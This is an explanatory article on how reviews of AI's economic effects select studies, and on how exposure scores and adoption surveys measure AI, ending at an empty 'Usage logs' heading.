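# Reviews of the empirical literature on the economic impacts of AI: what is measured and where evidence is thin

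## What the reviews are and how they choose their studies

Researchers who study the economic impacts of artificial intelligence (AI) try to measure how it affects the output of workers and firms, the number of jobs, and pay. Most of the recent work concerns generative AI, systems such as chatbots and coding assistants that produce text, code or images. An earlier kind of AI, predictive machine learning, is used to sort and forecast, for example by flagging suspicious card payments or predicting which film a customer will watch next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and since 2023 economists, management scholars and computer scientists have produced hundreds of studies of what happens when people use it or similar tools.

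Each of these studies covers only a small part of AI's economic impact. One tracks support agents at a single company, and another measures how long programmers take to complete a single exercise. Researchers therefore write reviews that gather the studies and try to work out what they show together. Officials and journalists often see the evidence only through these reviews, so it matters how reviewers choose which studies to include.

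### From one experiment to a policy claim

A single study's result can influence a well-known forecast, which reviews then cite. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on a whole economy, which required a figure for how much AI saves on the tasks people use it for. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, point out that he averaged the estimates of just two studies, one by Noy and Zhang on writing tasks and one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer support. He multiplied the average, 27%, by 0.57 to get an average cost saving of about 15%, which he used in the forecast. In August 2026 New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation published a literature review by Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026), *Artificial intelligence*, which places Acemoglu's work at the cautious end of the range and lists, among its takeaways for regulation, that the effects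 on growth are uncertain.

Researchers select a set of studies and combine their results, by formula or by judgment. A modeller then scales up the combined figure, using assumptions about how much of the economy's work AI can affect and how quickly firms will adopt it, and officials read the resulting forecast. A lopsided set of studies therefore skews both the combined figure and the forecast. The two studies Acemoglu used both deal with written text, which chatbots handle well, and an earlier forecast by Briggs and Kodnani at Goldman Sachs relied on estimates for AI that was not generative. Coupé and Wu wrote their review partly to give forecasters a broader starting point.

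### Outcomes, levels and designs

Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. For a single task, researchers measure it through speed, quantity or quality. Among the studies that Coupé and Wu collected, Gambacorta and colleagues counted the lines of code that programmers wrote over six weeks, Asam and Heller timed how long start-ups took to get their first funding, and Doshi and Hauser measured the creativity of short stories. For a country, economists use output per hour worked or total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The term "productivity" therefore covers measures as different as the creativity of a short story and national output per hour.

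Researchers also measure employment in several ways. In *Technology and jobs*, a review of research on four decades of technological change, Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022) accept the employment rate, the number of workers and the hours they work as direct measures. They treat a shift in the mix of high-skilled and low-skilled labour as a weaker sign, since the mix can change without anybody losing a job. Other researchers count job advertisements or freelance contracts.

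Wages are what employers pay for a given amount of work, while earnings also depend on how much work a person gets. A freelancer who keeps the same hourly rate but gets half the assignments has lower earnings at the same wage. *The Labor Market Impact of Generative AI* (Carbonara and Santarelli, 2025), a critical survey of the field, adds inequality as a separate category, covering gaps between groups of workers.

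Any of these outcomes can look different when measured for a task, a worker, a firm or the whole economy. Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026), a reader's guide from an American research organization, uses the example of a receptionist, who greets visitors, transcribes and proofreads. Grammar software may take over the proofreading but not the greeting, so a study of proofreading doesn't show how the software affects the receptionist's job as a whole, let alone how many receptionists firms will hire. Hötte and colleagues note that researchers who look only at certain firms or industries will miss any jobs that the technology creates elsewhere.

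Their own collection is spread fairly evenly: 45 studies of countries, 41 of industries, 38 of firms or individuals and 15 of regions, with some overlap. Research on generative AI is much more concentrated at the individual level, because so much of it consists of experiments on people doing particular tasks.

In a randomized experiment, researchers give some people access to AI at random and compare them with the rest. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck comes from the access. This can differ from the effect of using AI, because some people who get the tool never open it. Randomized experiments are good at establishing cause and effect, but they can be unrealistic because laboratory participants often do a short, tidy task invented for the study. Field experiments partly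 solve this problem by randomizing access among people doing their normal jobs.

A quasi-experiment relies on an event that nobody randomized. Coupé and Wu list some examples. Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Quispe and Grijalba compared countries with and without access to ChatGPT. Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer used the fact that Copilot, a coding assistant, supported the programming language Python but not R. In each case the researchers compare the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected one, and attribute the difference to AI.

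The comparison works only if the two groups were on the same path beforehand. If Python projects were already growing faster than R projects for some other reason, researchers would wrongly attribute that growth to Copilot. They check for this by looking at the months before the event. Teutloff and colleagues, for instance, used 1.2 million contracts on the freelancing platform Upwork. Carbonara and Santarelli find that study's conclusions more plausible because demand for the affected services was not already falling before ChatGPT came out. They also warn that such comparisons tend to capture the early, short-run effects of a single event and are less informative about how a labour market eventually adjusts.

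### Surveys, systematic reviews, meta-analyses and reviews that update themselves

The oldest and most common form is the narrative survey, in which an expert reads widely and writes up what seems important. A good one can weigh evidence that no formula could combine. The broadest recent one, *AI and jobs* by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), covers economic theory, scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, and evidence on actual outcomes. The OECD's *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship* keeps to experimental research. The Brookings Institution's *Research on AI and the labor market* describes its material as a selection of recent research, and Chandar's *AI and Labor Markets* (2025) includes Chandar's own paper on entry-level workers. Neither practice is improper, but readers of a narrative survey usually can't tell which studies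 the author saw and left out. Hötte and colleagues cite the resulting risk of bias as a reason for using a different method.

*White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026), by the advocacy group TechEquity, examines the data and methods of 28 widely cited studies on job losses. Choosing widely cited studies is a sensible way to check the research behind the headlines, but it would be a poor way to estimate the size of the effect, because studies with striking results are cited more often.

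In a systematic review, the reviewers state how they searched, what rules they used to admit studies and what they excluded. Most systematic reviews follow PRISMA, a reporting standard that includes a diagram of how many records were screened and how many were excluded at each stage. Hötte and colleagues searched one database, Web of Science, for papers that mention technology together with labour or employment, and found 8,748 records. Six people screened titles and abstracts, which left 252, and the three authors divided those among themselves and kept 127. They sorted each study by whether its results support a given effect, support it only for some groups or technologies, show a weak effect, or show none.

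This kind of sorting works well for studies that measure different things in different ways. But it can't show how large an effect is, and it gives a small, noisy study as much weight as a large, precise one.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically. The analysts convert each result into an effect size, a common scale that lets a study of coding be compared with a study of story writing, and compute an average that usually gives more weight to more precise estimates. They also measure how much the results vary beyond what chance would produce. *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) is a meta-analysis of studies of industrial robots. *Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market* (Carbonara, Santarelli and Tripathi, 2025) covers AI in a broad sense, and *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*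 (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) covers coding assistants.

All of these reviews start to go out of date as soon as they are published. The economist Alex Imas updates his narrative survey, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by hand, adding studies as they come out and rewriting the main text only when the overall story seems to shift. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a conventional meta-analysis of human-AI teamwork in 2024. In its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents do the whole job on a schedule, searching for new papers, judging them, extracting the numbers and recomputing the averages.

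The table lists the main reviews by date, with two from before the current wave for comparison.

| Review | Date | Type | Studies covered | Technology | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hötte and colleagues | 2022; journal version 2023 | Systematic review | 127 | Computers, robots, innovation and others | Employment |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Feb 2024 | Meta-analysis | 33 on employment, 19 on wages | Industrial robots | Employment, wages |
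| Carbonara, Santarelli and Tripathi | 2025 | Meta-analysis | 19 | AI, broadly defined | Employment, wages, productivity, skills, vacancies |
| OECD | 2025 | Narrative survey | Experimental research | Generative AI | Productivity, innovation, entrepreneurship |
| Coupé and Wu | May 2025 | Meta-analysis | 45 | Generative AI | Productivity at work |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Sept 2025 | Broad survey | Theory, exposure scores, evidence on effects | Mainly generative AI | Productivity, employment, inequality |
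| Maier and colleagues | May 2026 | Meta-analysis | 23 | Coding assistants | Productivity, learning |
| ILO | May 2026 | Narrative survey | Experiments, firm and platform data, surveys | Generative AI | Productivity, jobs, organization of work |
| TechEquity | 2026 | Critique of methods | 28 | AI | Job losses |
| Le Quesne and colleagues | Aug 2026 | Narrative survey for policy | Theory, forecasts, early evidence | Mainly language models | Growth, jobs, inequality, market power |
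| Vaccaro and colleagues | Oct 2026 | Self-updating meta-analysis | 420 | Generative AI | Performance on tasks |

These reviews are less independent of one another than they look in a list. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, builds on the literature review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, three of whom work at the agency, and adds surveys from seven countries. AutoAnalysis used the same literature review as one of its starting points. Two reviews may therefore agree because they include the same studies.

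### From 1,187 search results to 45 studies

Coupé and Wu first searched for "Gen AI" and "productivity" in the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. They used Scopus to extract the keywords of the papers it returned, added the relevant ones to the search, and repeated the process until nothing new turned up. The final search combined several names for the technology, including "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Copilot", with "productivity", "performance", "quality" or "quantity". It was limited to papers in English from 2023 onward and returned 687 records.

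They then searched Google Scholar with the expanded query and took the first 500 results by relevance. This practical cut-off makes the selection depend partly on Google's ranking, which nobody outside the company can reproduce exactly.

They then read titles and abstracts, skimmed the papers, and kept the 30 studies that used real data to show how people's use of generative AI affected productivity in a work setting. They found another 15 through the reference lists of those 30 and by following social media, for a total of 45. A third of the sample therefore came from outside the keyword search, which is a reason to doubt that a search string alone can find this literature. The studies are scattered over economics, computer science, marketing, law and medicine, and each field uses a different vocabulary.

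Four of the 45 studies did not report enough information to express their results as percentage changes, so the main calculation uses 1,161 estimates from the other 41. An earlier version of the review included 34 papers.

Maier and colleagues gave a fuller account of what they excluded. Their search of four databases returned 10,115 records, or 8,425 after they removed duplicates. The first author, screening alone, discarded 8,204 of those as off topic. The team could not obtain 17 of the remaining 221 papers. Of the 204 they could read, they excluded 135 because of their design, 27 because they belonged to another field and 25 because they did not report enough statistics. When an otherwise eligible paper lacked numbers they needed, they wrote to its authors, but none supplied them. That left 17 studies, and following citations added six more.

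Most writing about AI and programming contains no usable comparison between working with an AI tool and working without one.

### From 15,495 records to 420 papers

AutoAnalysis finds papers mainly by following citations. In June 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues assembled a starting set from two databases, the ACM Digital Library for computer science and the more general Web of Science. They searched for abstracts that mention a human, a generative AI system, some form of collaboration and an experiment. They then added the studies from twelve earlier reviews, on subjects from clinical medicine to creativity. After they removed duplicates, the starting set held 1,759 records.

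For every paper that passes the final check, a software agent retrieves all the papers it cites and all the papers that cite it. Any of these that pass become starting points for the next round. The collection had reached 15,495 records by October 26, 2026.

A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A reviewing agent then looked for a readable copy of each paper, read it and admitted 420, or a little under 3% of the records. An admitted paper must report an original experiment in which people work with generative AI, give the performance of people alone as well as of people with AI, and contain enough numbers to compute an effect size. It must also be peer-reviewed and in English. For each admitted paper, the agents record one effect size per combination of experiment, AI condition and outcome measure, 1,955 in all.

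Unlike a keyword search, the snowball search doesn't depend on the terms authors use. But the software will miss the work of any group of researchers who neither cite the included papers nor are cited by them.

### What the admission rules do to the answer

The requirement of peer review probably makes the largest difference. Maier and colleagues admit preprints, which are papers put online before a journal has accepted them, and eight of their fourteen productivity studies were preprints. AutoAnalysis would exclude all eight until a journal or conference accepted them. In economics the wait can be long. Coupé and Wu included a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on AI in product development in their review of May 2025, but the journal *Organization Science* didn't publish it until 2026. By the time a collection limited to peer-reviewed work can include such an experiment, the AI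 system that was current when the research began is at least a generation old.

Including only peer-reviewed studies has an advantage, because referees catch mistakes. But journals also favour striking results, so a review that excludes unpublished work may overrepresent them. The journal version of the review by Hötte and colleagues also covers only studies from peer-reviewed journals, but the restriction matters less there because its subject changed more slowly.

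The meta-analyses largely agree on excluding self-rated productivity. Coupé and Wu leave out studies of how productive workers feel. Maier and colleagues exclude such ratings because they think they measure something fundamentally different from output, and AutoAnalysis excludes papers that report only people's experience of using the tool. The ILO, however, draws on surveys in which workers estimate the time they have saved. Its figures reflect what people say about their ordinary working week, while those in the meta-analyses reflect what researchers recorded during a particular task, so both may be right even where they differ.

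Coupé and Wu exclude studies that compare people with AI tools operating without substantial human help, and AutoAnalysis requires every experiment to include people working with the AI system. These rules are right for studying whether AI helps a worker, but they omit evidence relevant to employment, because an employer deciding whether to fill a vacancy also wants to know how well the system performs alone. AutoAnalysis records the performance of AI alone where the experimenters measured it, but they did so in only 54 of 451 experiments. The rules will exclude more of the relevant evidence as firms hand over more whole tasks to AI agents.

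All three meta-analyses search only in English. Vaccaro and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it is hard to say how much it affects the results. Much of the research on Chinese firms, for example, appears in English, but that part may not be representative.

A review's definition of AI determines which technologies it covers, and the title may not show this. In their meta-analysis, Carbonara, Santarelli and Tripathi deliberately count ordinary machine learning as AI alongside generative systems. The 19 studies they include appeared between 2019 and 2024, but the underlying data run from the early 2000s to 2023, according to the survey by Carbonara and Santarelli. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, yet the survey discusses the results under the heading "GenAI and Employment". The meta-analysis is good evidence about the AI of the 2010s but thin evidence about chatbots, and a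 policymaker who reads only the survey's headings could easily miss the difference.

Reviewers also have to choose which numbers to take from each study, and their rules differ. Maier and colleagues take one result per study for each type of outcome. They prefer commits (the packages of changes that programmers submit to a project) to lines of code, because an AI assistant can pad code with comments and repetition. Coupé and Wu take every estimate they can convert, an average of 28 per study. Two teams following different rules could therefore average quite different sets of numbers from the same papers.

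### AI tools as reviewers

Some reviewers use AI for part or all of this work. Coupé and Wu tried using ChatGPT to extract estimates from tables and report mixed success. *Mapping the AI literature*, a Cambridge project by Poquiz and Hampton, used a small OpenAI model to screen papers on the economics of AI from four sources, two of which (NBER and SSRN) consist largely of working papers. AutoAnalysis automates the whole process, using OpenAI models to screen papers, read them and extract data, and an Anthropic model to check samples of their decisions.

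The Meta-Analysis of Economics Research Network (MAER-Net) has published reporting guidelines since 2013, and *Reporting Guidelines for Meta-Analysis in Economics* (Cook, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) updates them to cover the use of AI. Authors who use an AI tool should disclose its name, version, settings and date of use, and preferably their prompts. AI may replace one or both of the two people who would normally code the studies, but humans remain accountable for the findings. If an AI does the screening, a human should recheck 10% of its decisions or 100 records, whichever is more, and report the false-negative rate, the share of eligible studies that the AI wrongly rejected. For the coding of results, the default recheck is 10% or 20 studies. Authors can recheck less if the AI performs particularly well, provided they publish how often the human and the AI agreed.

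AutoAnalysis comes from management scholars, whom these guidelines do not bind, but the guidelines are still a useful standard for comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues disclose their methods well, naming the model and setting for each stage and printing their search strings. Their human checking falls far short of the guidelines' default, which would be about 1,550 checks for 15,495 screened records. They looked at 30 papers per stage, which they call a sanity check. The auditing model, which drew its own samples of 30, matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data. That last result is encouraging, because table-reading was the weak point until recently. But this is still one AI system checking another, and Vaccaro and colleagues concede that models from different companies may make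 the same mistakes.

Missed studies are the harder problem because they do not appear in the results. The screening agent discarded about 13,100 records. If it was wrong about one in twenty of them, some 650 papers would never have reached the full-text stage. A random sample of 30 decisions, about 25 of them rejections, would contain none of those errors more than a quarter of the time.

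## How studies measure AI itself

Before researchers can estimate how AI affects jobs or output, they have to decide which workers or firms it affects. In a randomized experiment, they know who got the tool because they handed it out. Outside experiments, nobody keeps such a list, so researchers use stand-ins: a score for each occupation, survey answers, the skills on people's résumés, patents, spending, or logs of chatbot conversations. These measures often disagree, sometimes enough to reverse a study's conclusion.

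Researchers don't agree on what counts as AI. When the US Census Bureau began asking businesses about it in 2023, its examples included machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks about eight specific technologies. The Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individual Americans, asks only about generative AI. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior executives about both AI in general and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that, in this survey, firms employing about 78% of the workforce used some kind of AI, while firms employing about 54% used LLMs. Since both figures come from the same survey, the 24-point gap is due to the definition.

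### Scoring one occupation

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Most scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes American occupations and lists the tasks in each.

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They asked, for each of 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, whether an LLM could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. A task gets the label E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if it would take extra software built on the LLM, and E0 if neither would help enough. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled the tasks separately.

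The researchers then used the labels to calculate three scores for each occupation. α (alpha) is the share of tasks labelled E1. β (beta) adds half the share labelled E2, on the reasoning that extra software takes further investment. ζ (zeta) adds the full E2 share instead of half. In all three scores, tasks that O\*NET marks as core count twice as much as those it marks as supplemental.

Take a receptionist. The tasks and labels in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, and a real O\*NET entry would be longer.

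| Task | Type | Weight | Label | Adds to α | Adds to β | Adds to ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet visitors and direct them | Core | 0.2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer calls and pass on messages | Core | 0.2 | E2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Schedule appointments | Core | 0.2 | E2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Draft and proofread letters | Core | 0.2 | E1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Transcribe recorded meetings | Supplemental | 0.1 | E2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
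| Sort and hand out the mail | Supplemental | 0.1 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | | **0.20** | **0.45** | **0.70** |

The receptionist's job is 20%, 45% or 70% exposed, depending on how much weight the researcher gives to tasks that AI could help with only through software not yet built. If "highly exposed" means more than 50%, the job qualifies only under ζ, which gives those tasks full weight.

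The real scores vary just as much. Using the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 under α, 0.30 under β and 0.46 under ζ. The share of occupations with more than half their tasks exposed is 2.3% under α, 21.6% under β and 47.3% under ζ. The paper's best-known finding, that about 19% of American workers could have at least half their tasks affected, uses β.

How tasks are weighted matters less. If every task counted equally, the receptionist's scores would be 17%, 42% and 67%. Eloundou and colleagues also weighted tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings, and the findings barely changed.

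Changing the labels has a bigger effect. If chatbots learn to handle calls and calendars without extra software, both tasks move from E2 to E1. The α score then triples to 60% and β rises to 65%, while ζ stays at 70%. A similar shift appears in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), which relabels the O\*NET tasks using AI models that must first look up evidence about each one. Far fewer tasks now need added software, because current AI agents can browse the web and operate digital tools themselves. But the share labelled as not exposed also rose, because the models had to account for physical and in-person requirements. The paper recommends treating older scores as dated measurements.

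The rule also excludes tasks that fall just short of the threshold. A task is not rated E1 if a chatbot cuts the time it takes by 45%, although many employers would value that saving. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it partly because raters find it easy to interpret.

### Who does the rating

In 2023, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of the labels for direct exposure, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because each put only about one task in seven in that category. The correlation between their ratings, which accounts for chance agreement, was only 0.22. It was much higher for the broader scores, at 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ, and averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels out some of the remaining noise. The human raters knew a lot about LLMs but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they mostly rated activities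 without knowing which jobs they belonged to.

Using AI models instead of people to rate exposure doesn't settle the matter, because the models' ratings differ too. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold, and agreement fell as low as 57%. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, according to *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an article by one of the three economists in IZA World of Labor. When the team used the scores to estimate effects at the county level, one model's ratings gave a clear negative result and another's gave a positive one that could have been due to chance.

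Some of this spread may reflect real progress in AI, if newer models based their ratings on more capable systems. But progress can't explain all of it, because models of about the same age also disagree. In one example from Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

A better rubric may make scores more consistent across models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses its own rubric, which includes a check for physical work, and compares three models from different companies on the same 17,951 tasks. Each model gave a score of zero to between 42.8% and 43.9% of the tasks it scored.

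The same paper's scores correlate at about 0.92 with the β scores overall, but at only around 0.4 among tasks that passed the check for physical work. The two methods agree that a chatbot can't do physical work, but they agree much less about which desk work it can do, which is the information most employment studies need. Rai's *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* argues that two of the most-cited scores, one of them GPT-4's ratings, largely relabel how cognitive a job is. If so, a study that finds falling employment in "exposed" occupations may be measuring the effect of some other change that affected office workers.

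### Different scores pick out different workers

Other research teams built their scores from different inputs. Frey and Osborne (2017) asked AI experts to label a selection of whole occupations as automatable or not, and trained software to extend the labels to the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) had crowdsourced raters judge how suitable each task was for machine learning. Felten and colleagues took experts' assessments of progress in areas such as image recognition, and had online workers link those areas to human abilities such as oral comprehension. The researchers then added up the abilities each occupation needs.

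Other studies start from patents. Webb (2020) extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. The matching is easy to follow, but it misses patents that describe the same activity in other words. Septiandri and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare the meaning of the two texts, which finds more matches but makes them harder to explain. Gmyrek and colleagues (2023) instead had ChatGPT rate the tasks in an international classification of occupations, which extends the method of Eloundou and colleagues beyond the United States.

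Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues converted all these scores to one list of American occupations and compared them. The table gives each score's correlation with wages and its highest-scoring occupation. A positive correlation means that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed.

| Score | Correlation with wages | Most exposed occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Data entry keyers |
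| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | −0.07 | Concierges |
| Webb | 0.27 | Marine engineers, astronomers and others (tied) |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 | Genetic counselors |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 | Survey researchers |
| Septiandri and colleagues | 0.18 | Cardiovascular technologists |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | 0.28 | Data entry keyers |

The oldest of these scores shows automation threatening low-paid workers, while most later ones show it reaching well-paid workers. A study of inequality could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the score it uses. The reversal partly reflects a change in technology, since Frey and Osborne treated creative and social skills as barriers to automation, and generative AI has weakened them.

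The scores agree better on broad groups of occupations. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues averaged them, business and finance, computing, sales, and office support ranked highest. A weakness of this average is that it mixes a forecast from the 2010s with ratings of chatbots. Webb's patent-based score also differs from the others. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) builds an index from the ratings of nine LLMs, and its ranking of workers correlates at about 0.75 to 0.80 with the scores of Eloundou and Felten but only 0.31 with Webb's.

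A deeper problem is that researchers have no common interpretation of what a high score means for a worker, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out. It could mean that the job will disappear, that it will change, or that the worker will need retraining. Scores also don't account for what AI costs, whether the law allows it in a given job, or how likely employers are to adopt it. And they are based on how firms organize work today. Whether AI can write a monthly report matters little if the firm redesigns its process and no longer needs the report.

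### The June 2026 critique

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), from Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, examines what happens when people reuse such scores years later and in other countries. It follows the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues through later academic, industry and government work. Eloundou and colleagues openly listed the weaknesses of their method, but people who reuse the scores often omit those warnings.

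The scores describe what an LLM could do in early 2023. Lund and colleagues estimate that the leading models have since improved by 26% on an index of AI capabilities. That figure is hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero, but nobody doubts that the models have improved.

The scores also describe American jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark could include only occupations that match cleanly between the American and international classifications. O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, who label the data used to train AI models and often live in poorer countries.

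Lund and colleagues' third objection is to treating a job as a list of tasks. Such a list omits judgment, trust and the way one piece of work feeds into the next. They note that the models' scores in Yin and colleagues' study differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. The scores are therefore least reliable for many of the jobs where policymakers most need them.

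The critique describes several newer kinds of measure. Some researchers test AI agents on real freelance projects, so the score changes as the technology does. Frank and colleagues combine several exposure scores, because individual scores correlate weakly and sometimes point in opposite directions. Demirer and colleagues treat work as a chain of steps, in which AI is most useful when it can take over several adjacent ones. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers which of 844 tasks they would like AI to take over. Most of these measures still describe potential rather than actual use, which researchers have to measure by asking people or watching them.

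### Why adoption figures disagree

Estimates of AI use vary widely between surveys. The Census Bureau's survey found that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries found that 70% of firms use AI, with little effect so far on output or jobs (Werner, 2026, *New International Survey Finds 70% of Firms Using AI*). Gallup (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

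| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2025 | Businesses | AI in any business function | 18% of firms |
| Census Bureau, latest in Lichtenberg | Businesses | AI in any business function | 25% of establishments |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Senior executives | AI; LLMs | 78%; 54% (by employment) |
| Four-country survey, 2026 | Senior executives | AI | 70% of firms |
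| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Generative AI at work | 41% at all; 12% daily |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employees | AI in their role | 53% a few times a year; 32% a few times a week; 16% daily |

These figures can nearly all be right at once, because they answer different questions.

The wording of survey questions strongly affects measured adoption. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and many respondents apparently didn't count uses such as a marketing chatbot. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Very little of that increase can have been real growth, so a chart that doesn't mark the change in wording will greatly overstate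 how fast adoption grew.

The new wording also changed the comparison between industries. Allen's figures imply that reported AI use rose from roughly 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Professional services firms looked almost five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

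Wording even affects whether the United States or Europe appears to use more AI. Surveys of workers show more use in the United States, while surveys of firms had shown more in Europe. The economists at the St. Louis Fed attribute the contradiction mainly to the old Census question, which was narrower than Eurostat's question about use for any purpose. They used the European data to predict what a broader question would find in the United States and got 34%, twice what the Census Bureau later measured with its own broader question. The phrase about goods and services therefore explains only part of the gap. The economists suspect that Eurostat's list of eight technologies also helps respondents remember uses that they would miss with one general question.

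The measured adoption rate also depends on how firms are weighted. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of the workforce, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. If 15% of small firms, 30% of medium-sized firms and 60% of large firms used AI, the adoption rate would be 16% counting each firm once and 43% weighting each firm by its number of employees.

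Weighting has a smaller effect in the Census Bureau's own data. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted news summary of a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, also weighted by employment, gave 78% at about the same time. Weighting therefore accounts for a good part of the difference between the Census and executive surveys, but far from all of it.

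Some of the rest may come from who answers. About one in ten businesses tell the Census Bureau that they don't know whether they use AI. An executive may know more than whoever fills in a government form, but may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Allen raises the possibility that this inflates the figures. Some employees are also unsure about their organization's use of AI. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports Gallup findings that 52% of employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, while 47% said their organization had introduced it and one in five didn't know whether it had.

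Surveys of firms and surveys of workers also count different things. If 100 people in a company of 1,000 use a chatbot, a survey of firms counts the company as one adopter. An employment-weighted survey of firms counts all 1,000 employees as working for an adopter, while a survey of workers counts only the 100 who use the chatbot.

Finally, the result depends on how much use counts as adoption. Gallup's 53% and 16% come from the same survey and differ only in how often people must use AI to be counted. The 53% includes someone who asked a chatbot for help with a speech twice in a year. The Atlanta Fed also found light use when it asked executives how much they used AI themselves. The most common answer, given by 35%, was up to an hour a week. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that adoption is growing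 fast but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Allen recommends using the Census for the share of businesses that use AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the executives' answers as an upper limit on how many people have access to AI at work. Daily use is probably the most informative figure for a study of productivity, because a tool that is rarely used can't do much for output.

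### Staff, patents and spending

Surveys of AI use go back only a few years and seldom identify individual firms, so researchers who want a longer record of particular companies often look at whom those companies employ. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used employees' résumés to measure how many people with AI skills each firm had. They found that firms investing more in AI by this measure grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mostly by developing new products. Other researchers count the AI skills that firms ask for in job advertisements, which show what a firm wants sooner than résumés do, though the firm may never fill the post.

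Counting specialists made sense in the 2010s, when a company that wanted AI usually had to build it. It works less well now that a company can buy a subscription. A law firm may give every lawyer a chatbot without hiring any machine learning engineers, and it will then appear in the résumé data as a firm with no AI. Studies that use this measure are therefore mostly about firms that develop AI systems, even when the measure is called "AI adoption".

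Patents are a limited measure of AI. *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2021) presents patents as a way to identify firms that produce innovations, and proposes job data for finding the firms that use them. A patent's importance can also take time to show. Kogan and colleagues, for instance, identify breakthrough patents partly by how often later patents cite them, so a recent breakthrough may not count yet.

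Investment figures are more up to date. In a tracker that Lichtenberg describes, Goldman Sachs economists estimate that annual AI hardware investment in the US national accounts is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Most of this money goes to data centers and their equipment, and a few technology companies spend much of it. Their spending reflects how much computing capacity they expect to sell, which could be far more than their customers now use. Carollo and colleagues attribute the boom to both current and expected future demand. A hospital's monthly AI subscription adds nothing directly to the hardware figure, however much its doctors use the tool.

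### Usage logs

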